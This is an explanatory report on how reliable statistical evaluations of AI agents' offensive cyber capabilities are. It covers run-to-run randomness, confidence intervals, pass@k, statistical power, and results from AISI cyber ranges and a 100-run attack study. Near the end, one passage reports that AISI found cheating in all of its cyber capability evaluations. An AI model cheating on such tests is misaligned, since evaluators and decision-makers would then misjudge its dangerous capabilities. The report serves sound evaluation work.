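# Statistical reliability of evaluations of language-model agents on cyber tasks

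## What is measured on a cyber range, and how chance enters the score

Governments and AI companies test how well language models can attack computer systems by using targets built for the purpose. The evaluator connects a model to a simulated network, sets a goal, and records whether the model reaches it, how far it gets, how long it takes and how much text it consumes. Two attempts by the same model at the same network often end differently. A published score is therefore an estimate from a limited number of attempts, and its usefulness depends on that number and on what the evaluator wants the score to represent.

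### Ranges, tasks, agents and runs

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a format also used in human competitions. Ghanem (2025) described how it works in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on his work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The player connects to a vulnerable server that holds a hidden string of characters, the flag, and scores by returning that string. A program can grade the answer by comparing two strings. Ghanem noted one weakness, which is that the result is only a yes or no, so evaluators who want to know how far an agent got have to add checkpoints or read the logs.

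A cyber range is a simulated computer network, built for practice or testing, that an agent attacks or defends over many steps. Ghanem distinguishes ranges from CTF tasks in three ways: a range resembles the systems the evaluator worries about, its layout forces the attacker to carry knowledge from one part of the network to another, and it can measure effects other than whether the attacker found a string. CTF tasks mostly run in a handful of containers (lightweight isolated software environments) that can all connect to one another. Papers use the term "cyber range" differently, though. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) lists ten "cyber ranges" with 14 challenges between them, and several are small practice machines from public collections. A success rate "on cyber ranges" can refer to a puzzle that takes an afternoon or a whole corporate network, depending on the paper.

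AISI's The Last Ones is a large range. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

A cyber range evaluation tests an agent, which is a language model combined with a harness. The model alone only produces text, in pieces called tokens. The harness is software that passes it observations, executes the commands it writes (its tool calls) and enforces limits on time and tokens. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "agent harness", which lets the model act, from an "evaluation harness", which administers and grades the test, and concludes that a score always measures the model and the agent harness together. Here, "harness" covers both kinds.

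Seemingly trivial harness decisions can change the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) finds that benchmark scores depend on the protocol. It draws on AISI data from The Last Ones and from 71 CTF tasks. In those tests, the harness gave the model feedback on whether it had completed the task, and summarised earlier parts of long runs so that the model could continue past the limit of its working memory. Without the feedback or the summaries, the same model might have scored differently.

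A run is one attempt by one agent at one task or range from a fresh start. The literature uses many names for it, including "trial" (Anthropic) and "trajectory" (McFadyen and colleagues).

### What evaluators record

The strictest outcome is whether the agent reached the final goal, and the success rate is the share of runs in which it did. A second outcome is the number of steps completed, which gives partial credit. Evaluators also log how many tokens each run used and how long it took.

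The same runs can look quite different depending on which of these outcomes is used. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Measured by full completion, Opus 4.6 scores zero, the same as a model that cannot take the first step, even though it completed half the steps on average.

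The step count is also hard to interpret, because steps differ in difficulty, and on a range where each step opens the way to the next, one obstacle can keep an agent from attempting any of the later steps. AISI gives the example of Cooling Tower, a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never reached the industrial equipment, so we can infer little from the failure about its skill with that equipment.

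Graders should check the state of the target. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run, where an agent may claim success, from the outcome, which is what changed in the environment.

### Where the chance comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Each drawn token is added to the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so a single different token can change the rest of the run.

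Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the size of this effect on programming tasks. They ran three models on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, using two harnesses and two temperature settings. They repeated the full set of tasks ten times for each combination of model, harness and temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, although the agent was unchanged. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

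A small difference between two runs can change the outcome, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random. In one pair, two runs of the same model on the same bug produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then one searched for a piece of code inside a particular file, while the other searched the whole directory. The first run put its repair in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

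In September 2025, Horace He traced the cause of these differences in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition depends slightly on its order. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and for speed it may split up its additions differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same request can therefore yield slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times, and when two candidate tokens are almost tied, this difference determines which one is more probable.

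The lab asked an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

When the lab replaced the server's arithmetic with routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all thousand answers were identical. Such routines are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in its own implementation. An evaluator can install them only on servers she controls, which rules out most of the commercial models whose cyber skills governments want to know about. They also would not make a score more precise, because a deterministic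 agent repeats one of the many paths it might have taken, and a trivial change to the prompt could put it on another. Identical repeats are useful for finding faults in a harness, but they provide no more information than a single run about how often an agent succeeds.

The environment also adds variation. Commands take longer in some runs than in others, and machines on the simulated network start up in a different order. The harness also has to cut off whatever takes too long. In the main experiment of McFadyen and colleagues, which covered programming and mathematics, the harness stopped any tool call after 180 seconds and returned an error. With such a limit, a command that takes 175 seconds on a lightly loaded machine and 185 on a busy one can return a result in one run and an error in the next.

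Results may well vary more from run to run on long attacks than on programming tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues expect differences between runs to grow with run length, but they did not test this. Their harnesses kept the whole history of a run, whereas runs on The Last Ones rely on summaries that the model writes, and each summary is another point where two runs can diverge.

The last source of chance is the choice of tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats a benchmark of 200 programming problems as one sample of all possible programming problems; another sample would produce a somewhat different ranking of the models. The choice of tasks affects cyber evaluations even more, because ranges are expensive to build and evaluators have few of them.

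### Success on this range, or on ranges of this kind

If an agent completes a range in 7 of 20 runs, the 35% success rate can be used to estimate either the probability that this agent completes this range or the probability that it completes a range of this kind, including ranges nobody has built. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate its estimand.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) drew this distinction for AI benchmarks in general. *New Report*, the summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published alongside the paper, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence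 intervals because they must allow for chance in which questions the benchmark included. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

In the programming experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 tasks. Its score varied from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which describes the uncertainty about its performance on these particular tasks. The uncertainty about its performance on similar tasks is larger. If we treat the 500 results of a single pass as independent draws from a population of tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

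A single range is a benchmark with one question. More runs make the estimate for that range more precise, but they do not remove the effect of chance in its design, such as a route that happens to suit the agent or software well covered in its training data. Estimating how much success varies between ranges requires at least two ranges, and an estimate from only two is almost worthless.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* relates models' success to the time human experts need for a task, and states its sample result only for tasks "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". AISI left its ranges out of that calculation because it had only two. The claim that a model "can take over small corporate networks" is about small corporate networks in general, so evidence from one network supports it only as far as one believes that network is typical.

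### From a count to an interval

The standard model for a count of successes is the binomial distribution. It assumes that every run has the same probability of success, p, and that no run affects another. The probability of exactly k successes in n runs is then

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For an agent with a true probability of 35%, twenty runs will bring between 4 and 10 successes about nine times in ten. Its published score could be 20% or 50% with no change in its ability. Both assumptions can fail in practice, for instance when a company alters a hosted model halfway through a test.

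The standard error measures how much the observed rate p̂ would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise:

SE = √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / n )

For 7 successes in 20 runs, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 20), or 10.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed success rate, from 14% to 56%.

That recipe breaks down when runs are few or the rate is close to 0% or 100%, which is where many cyber results lie. For 0 successes in 20 runs the standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if twenty failures had proved success impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. It asks which values of p are compatible with the observed rate, and it computes the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

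( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂ (1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 7 in 20, z²/n is 0.192. The expression becomes (0.446 ± 0.230) / 1.192, so the interval runs from 18% to 57%. For 0 in 20 it runs from 0% to 16%, and an agent that has never succeeded may still succeed one time in seven. Five successes in five runs, a perfect score on the number of runs that AISI commonly gives each CTF task, yield an interval from 57% to 100%.

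If evaluators repeated the set of runs many times and built a 95% interval in this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability of success on that range. The intervals do not account for how the result might differ on another range.

### The bootstrap and pass@k

The binomial formulas apply only to yes-or-no outcomes. For an average number of steps or a median time, evaluators can use the bootstrap, which treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened. With ten step counts, for example, the evaluator draws ten at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and computes their average. She repeats this a thousand times or more. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

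If there are several tasks, the resampling can reflect both sources of chance by drawing tasks first, then runs within each drawn task. AISI used 1,000 such hierarchical resamples for its estimates of how long a task models can complete. A single range provides only one task to draw, so the bootstrap, like the Wilson interval, gives no information about other ranges.

The bootstrap also fails when every result is the same. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks in every run, so resampling those runs can never produce a failure. Small samples cause a milder form of the same problem, since a bootstrap from five runs cannot produce a value outside the range of those five. Some of AISI's charts show the range from the worst run to the best instead of a confidence interval. That range tends to widen as runs are added, while a confidence interval narrows.

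Another way to summarise repeated runs is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Its counterpart pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues give the usual estimator. For one task with c successes in n runs,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. For 7 successes in 20 runs and k = 3, there are 1,140 groups of three and 286 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 75%. Only 35 groups contain three successes, so pass^3 is 3%. An evaluator could truthfully report the single-run success rate of 35%, the pass@3 of 75% or the pass^3 of 3% from the same twenty runs. The uncertainty also carries over to pass@3, where the Wilson limits of 18% and 57% for a single run become 45% and 92%.

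Computing pass@k for each task before averaging matters because success rates differ between tasks. The agent with the 34.4% average reached a pass@5 of 52.9%. If it had had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved 88% of them within five tries. Its actual pass@5 was much lower because it solved some tasks nearly every time and would not have solved others in fifty tries.

Whether pass@k is the right metric for an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. On AISI's ranges, a failed attempt only uses up tokens, because the institute built them without active defenders and did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm. In a defended network, the first failure might alert somebody, which would make the target harder to attack on the second attempt.

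### Comparing two agents

Most readers of an evaluation want to know whether one agent is better than another. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both agents had the same probability of success. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the difference is conventionally called significant at the 5% level.

Many people compare the two confidence intervals by eye instead. Stanford AIMS Lab treats overlapping intervals as a sign that a leaderboard cannot support the comparison. This is a sound warning but too strict a test. If one agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and another in 65 of 100, their Wilson intervals (40% to 60% and 55% to 74%) overlap, yet chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time.

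A test can also miss a difference that exists. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference is real, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. Power depends on the number of runs and on the size of the difference, for which a convenient measure is Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

with the angles in radians. The point of the transformation is that rates near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50% do, so a gap of ten points is easier to detect at the edges than in the middle. After the transformation the sampling variance is about 1/n whatever the rate. The difference between two agents with n runs each then has a variance of about 2/n, and 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level requires

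n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / h² ≈ 15.7 / h²

runs per arm, an arm being the set of runs that belongs to one agent. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True success rates | Cohen's h | Runs per arm (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 20% | 0.28 | 195 |
| 50% against 60% | 0.20 | 390 |
| 50% against 70% | 0.41 | 93 |
| 30% against 60% | 0.61 | 42 |
| 50% against 80% | 0.64 | 38 |
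| 50% against 90% | 0.93 | 19 |

Halving the difference between two agents' success rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. With ten runs per arm, a common size for a cyber range, the effect size h must be about 1.25 for 80% power, as with success rates of 50% and 97%. If the true rates are 50% and 60%, ten runs per arm give about 7% power. A finding of "no significant difference" would then be likely whether or not the agents differed, so it is little evidence either way.

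Bjarnason and colleagues recommend about nine runs per agent to detect an improvement of two percentage points, but each of their runs is a pass through all 500 tasks, so nine of them are 4,500 runs in the sense used here. They also measure success on those fixed tasks, where random variation averages out quickly over repeated runs.

That efficiency isn't possible on a range, because each run gives one yes-or-no result and may use up to 100 million tokens. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one on The Last Ones would take about 780 runs across the two agents. If every run used its full budget, they would use 78 billion tokens, three times the total for the experiment with 60,000 programming runs.

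## Ten attempts at a simulated corporate network: the UK AI Security Institute's results

AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate segments). The agent begins with access to the network. AISI's experts planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a chain of 32 steps, so a complete route to the goal always exists.

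Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, at the end of that month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs. In May AISI reported 3 of 10 and did not mention the earlier figure. By then AISI had also tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 runs.

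The next results came in July from a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, completed the range in one of ten runs. By then, four closed models, whose developers keep their parameters private, had completed it, and the best two had done so in 6 and 7 of ten runs.

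| Reported | Model | Completed | 95% Wilson interval | Average steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% | 16 | AISI |
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 22 | AISI |
| End of April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | | Axios |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | | AISI |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | | AISI |
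| July | Best closed model (unnamed) | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | | UK AISI and CAISI |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |

### Three successes against six

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the older one. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. It suits small samples because it counts possibilities instead of relying on an approximation. The two checkpoints had 9 successes in 20 runs between them. If they were equally able, the 9 successes could fall anywhere among the 20 runs, and the probability that exactly k of them belong to the older checkpoint is

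P(k) = C(10, k) · C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

The nine successes can fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways. The older checkpoint has three or fewer successes in 31,060 of these, and the newer one does in another 31,060. Together they make up 37% of the total, so p = 0.37. Equally able checkpoints would differ by at least this much in over a third of such experiments.

Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a confidence interval for the difference that runs from 12 percentage points in favour of the older checkpoint to 60 in favour of the newer. Ten runs each were unlikely to show which checkpoint was better, since distinguishing a 30% success rate from 60% with 80% power takes about 42 runs each. With ten, a true improvement of that size would give p below 0.05 in Fisher's test only about one time in eight. If one model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, another must succeed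 in at least 9 of 10 for the difference to be significant.

AISI described the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger, and it had evidence beyond The Last Ones. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10 runs, while the older one had never completed it. AISI's April post does not give the older checkpoint's number of runs on Cooling Tower. If there were ten, an exact test that compares the checkpoints within each range and then combines the comparisons gives p of about 0.07. AISI's judgement is therefore plausible, but the results from the two ranges alone are not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

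The comparison between companies was even weaker. Axios described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs, citing results on CTF tasks and on the range, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. The interval for the difference on the range extends from GPT-5.5 being 44 percentage points behind to it being 26 ahead, so ten runs each could not have shown that the two models were close.

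UK AISI and CAISI made a stronger claim about Kimi K3, which they said "performs significantly below" the leading US models on The Last Ones. They published 95% confidence intervals for a separate benchmark, but neither an interval nor a test for this range. The completion counts alone leave some doubt, because comparing Kimi K3's 1 of 10 with 7 of 10 gives p = 0.02, but comparing it with 6 of 10 gives p = 0.06. The step counts are stronger evidence, with Kimi K3 reaching step 17 on average and the leading US models 28.5. Even if single runs varied with a standard deviation of 8 steps, a gap of 11.5 between two groups of ten would be about three standard errors, so "significantly" is probably right.

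### What the average step count adds

The average step count gives failed runs partial credit, but it is not evidence independent of the completion rate, because each completed run counts as 32 steps in the average.

In the April results, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or 220 steps in total. The three completed runs account for 96 of these, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average of 16 for Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead over the older model therefore comes from the three completed runs.

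Kimi K3's average of 17 steps depends even more on a single run, the only one it completed. The other nine averaged about 15. Kimi K3 ranks above Opus 4.6 on average steps, but would probably rank level with or below it if the completed run had stalled where the others did.

The published figures also set a minimum for the uncertainty of Mythos Preview's average. Three runs completed 32 steps and the other seven averaged about 18. Even if those seven had all stopped at the same step, the standard deviation across the ten runs would be 6.9 steps and the standard error of the average 2.2. Any spread among the seven would make both larger. The lead over Opus 4.6 is therefore at most 2.8 standard errors, and about 2.2 if Opus 4.6's runs had a standard deviation of 5 steps. This lead in average steps is better evidence of a difference than the completion counts (3 against none, Fisher's test p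 = 0.21), but it is still not overwhelming.

Averages also hide where agents get stuck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* traces the progress of GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautioned that such a curve does not show the cause, which might be a lack of skill at that step or an inability to keep a long attack organised. An average of 11 steps could come from ten runs that all stopped at step 11, or from five that stopped at step 2 and five that stopped at step 20. These patterns would have quite different implications for a defender.

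Step counts also aren't comparable between ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, so one step is a seventh of that range but only one thirty-second of The Last Ones. Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by reporting the share of runs that pass each major milestone. They can calculate a Wilson interval for each share, and a sudden drop between milestones shows where the agents fail.

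### The shaded band in the chart

AISI's main chart of The Last Ones plots the average number of steps against tokens used, with one line per model and a shaded band from the worst run to the best at each token budget. Unlike a confidence interval, this band tends to widen as the evaluator adds runs.

If runs are independent and ties are rare, the probability that one further run falls within the band between the lowest and highest of n earlier runs is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 67% for five runs, 82% for ten and 88% for fifteen. A model with more runs will tend to have a wider band than an equally variable model with fewer, so even a careful reader could mistake the better-tested model for the more variable one.

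In the April chart, the number of runs changes partway along some lines. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that point. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the number drops from 10 to 5. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have 10 runs throughout. AISI marked the change with a dashed vertical line and gave the numbers in the caption, but the drop still affects both the band and the average.

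The band can narrow at the dashed line just because ten runs have left the sample. The average can jump there too. Suppose 15 runs have completed 8 steps on average at 10 million tokens, and the five that continue average 10. The line then rises by two steps although no run has made progress. The average is also less certain beyond the dashed line, with a standard error about 1.7 times as large if the runs vary as much as before. AISI does not explain in its caption how it chose the five longer runs. Choosing them without regard to progress would only add noise, but favouring promising runs would bias the rest of the line upwards.

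AISI's July chart also mixes two measures, with most lines showing a model's average over ten runs and some showing its best attempt. The best of ten runs is nearly always better than the average, and it tends to improve as runs are added, so one model's best attempt is not directly comparable with another's average.

A bootstrap interval around each average, computed from the same runs at every token budget, would avoid most of these difficulties. With ten runs or fewer, the evaluator could also plot each run as a thin line.

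### When every run fails

Before May no model had completed Cooling Tower. Such a row of failures still limits how likely success can be. If the true probability of success is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a row 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It overestimates the bound for very small samples, where the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is easy to compute.

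| Failures in a row | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The Wilson limit for ten failures is 28%, slightly higher than the exact bound because it belongs to a two-sided interval.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, but without the number of runs, we can't put a bound on its chance of success. If AISI made ten attempts, the older checkpoint may still have had a one-in-four chance of completing the range. A model with a 20% chance would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. The three successes in May could therefore reflect a better checkpoint, better luck or both.

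It also matters whether the attempts repeat one task or cover different ones. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 real software vulnerabilities, and it did not reach the most severe outcome on any of them. Because each attempt was at a different vulnerability, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7% on the share of similar vulnerabilities on which the model would reach that outcome, provided that the 41 are typical. Forty-one failures at one vulnerability would provide almost no evidence about the others.

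In December 2026 the institute reported a more important case of zero successes, by GPT-5.6 Sol on a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as having stronger security controls and no planted route. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) adds AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. Neither Mathur nor Infobae says how many attempts GPT-5.6 Sol made. If it failed 12 times, the upper bound on its success rate would be 22%, for that set-up only.

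The missing number of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol hardly affects the comparison. Even if it had only three attempts, 0 of 3 against 12 of 12 gives p = 0.002. A dozen runs are plenty to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that never does. But we cannot use them to rank the two Astra models by success rate, since both have perfect scores with Wilson intervals that start at about 75%.

Zero Energy also shows how much a score depends on the range. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones on AISI's July chart, but the same model scored zero on Zero Energy. An interval calculated from repeated runs on The Last Ones could not have predicted that zero.

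A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The perfect scores therefore measure success on an easier range than the one AISI had designed. More runs would have made that measurement more precise but would not have corrected for the fault.

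### Whether one success is enough

Some of these calculations may seem irrelevant to a reader who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because one completed attack shows that the model can do it, whatever the interval. UK AISI and CAISI used this reasoning when they inferred from Kimi K3's single completion that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it access.

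The reasoning is sound for a claim about what is possible. It also matters in practice, because an attacker may be able to try again. A model with a 10% chance of success per run has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent runs. At the lower end of Kimi K3's interval, just under 2%, an attacker would need 39 runs for a 50% chance of at least one success, and might not get that many attempts against a defended network.

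An argument that rests on a single success also requires that success to be genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If one of six successes in ten attempts is spurious, the success rate falls by ten percentage points, but if the only success is spurious, the argument fails.

Comparisons between Mythos Preview's two checkpoints, and between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, do need intervals, as do claims about trends. The best published score on The Last Ones rose from 3 of 10 in April to 6 in May and 7 by July, but AISI was also testing more models, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the model's ability. If the four closed models that had completed the range by July all had a true success rate of 50%, their highest score would be at least 7 of 10 about half the time.

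The evidence for a break in April is stronger. AISI ran six earlier models up to the full 100 million tokens, for a total of 40 runs, and none of those runs was completed. Comparing that with Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 runs gives p = 0.006. This result is rough because pooling treats six different models as one, but it uses evidence that a comparison with Opus 4.6 alone leaves out.

Claims that a model can't do something need strong evidence, which they often lack. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported in April that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had written only that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems, because its test ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools. AISI had no runs against a hardened network, so its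 results are compatible with any success rate on one.

Evidence that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks can matter in a decision to release it. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting) that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. An argument based on failed runs would need many of them. About 300 failures in a row would put the chance of success below 1% per run, but an attacker with ten tries could still have almost a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that chance below 5%, the evaluator would need about 585 failures in a row, which could take 58 billion tokens on The Last Ones. The bound would hold only for that network, harness and token budget.

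## One hundred runs per model against one target

Evaluators can do many more than ten runs per model when the target is small. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. The models were already old when the preprint appeared in May 2026. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that it would retire the tested version of Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June (*Model deprecations*). The study therefore provides little evidence about what current models can do, but it is useful for measuring how much an agent's results vary when the target stays the same.

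### The experiment

The server offered three services (a web shop, a remote login and a file store), each with a well-known weakness. A run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three.

Besides Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, Erdem tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, an open model that ran locally. The harness gave each model instructions that described the task as an authorised security test and listed the phases of the attack in order. In each iteration the model wrote one command, and the harness executed it and returned the output. A run normally ended when the model reported that the attack was complete, or after 25 iterations. The harness also prompted models to keep the attack moving, for instance by directing a model to the next phase after three iterations in a row on one service. The success rates therefore measure how the models performed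 with this guidance.

A hundred runs per model was unusual. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed the evaluations of 18 earlier attack agents. Fourteen reported the number of runs per model, and the median was five and the maximum ten. If two agents have true success rates of 85% and 56%, the rates Erdem observed for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, the weaker agent will match or beat the stronger one in about a quarter of comparisons that use five runs each.

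A few earlier evaluations looked at consistency. In *AUTOPENBENCH*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) ran an agent based on GPT-4o ten times on each of two tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. The agent solved the easier task every time and exploited the harder one in 4 of 10 runs (Wilson interval 17% to 69%). Ten runs were enough to show that the agent was unreliable on the harder task, but left its success rate very uncertain.

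*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) used only three runs per task and counted the tasks that an agent solved all three times. Anthropic's Claude Code solved about 75% of the tasks all three times. Three runs are a weak check of consistency, because an agent with an 80% chance of solving a task still has about an even chance of solving it three times in a row.

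### Success rates and failures

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% Wilson interval | Average services exploited | Stopped too early | Reached the cap without full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77% to 91% | 2.69 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51% to 70% | 1.93 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46% to 65% | 2.50 | 21 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 18% to 34% | 1.65 | 72 | 3 |

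Gemini's interval lies entirely above those of the other three models, and Qwen's lies entirely below the rest. Claude is only five percentage points ahead of GPT-4o-mini, and the interval for their difference runs from a 9-point lead for GPT-4o-mini to an 18-point lead for Claude. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which gives advice on evaluating attack agents, warns against treating such a result as evidence of no difference when there are few runs. Here, even 100 runs per model are too few to establish whether the two differ.

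The models failed in different ways. Qwen usually stopped too soon. In 52 runs it declared the attack complete before it had exploited all three services, and in another 20 it gave up within three iterations. Gemini's eight early stops followed a first scan in which the server wrongly appeared to be down. GPT-4o-mini reached the cap in 72 runs, including 49 in which it had already exploited all three services. A service outage cut short all 39 of Claude's failed runs. Two models with the same success rate could therefore need different remedies, since a higher cap might help GPT-4o-mini but would do almost nothing for Qwen.

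The ranking also depends on what counts as exploiting a service. For the file store, the agent only had to list the contents, not open the password file it found there. Gemini listed the contents in 85 runs but read the passwords in only two (Wilson interval 0.6% to 7.0%). Qwen read them in 60 runs, GPT-4o-mini in 52 and Claude in 26. If full success had required reading the passwords, Gemini would have had at most 2 successes. GPT-4o-mini would have had at least 8, because its 56 full successes and the 52 runs in which it read the passwords must overlap in at least 8 of the 100 runs. Gemini would therefore have ranked behind GPT-4o-mini. A reader who saw only the headline rates could not have discovered this, however many runs were added.

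### Thirty-seven significance tests

Erdem compared every pair of models on several measures, and the two published comparison tables contain 37 tests. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when no real difference exists. With 37 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁷, or 85%.

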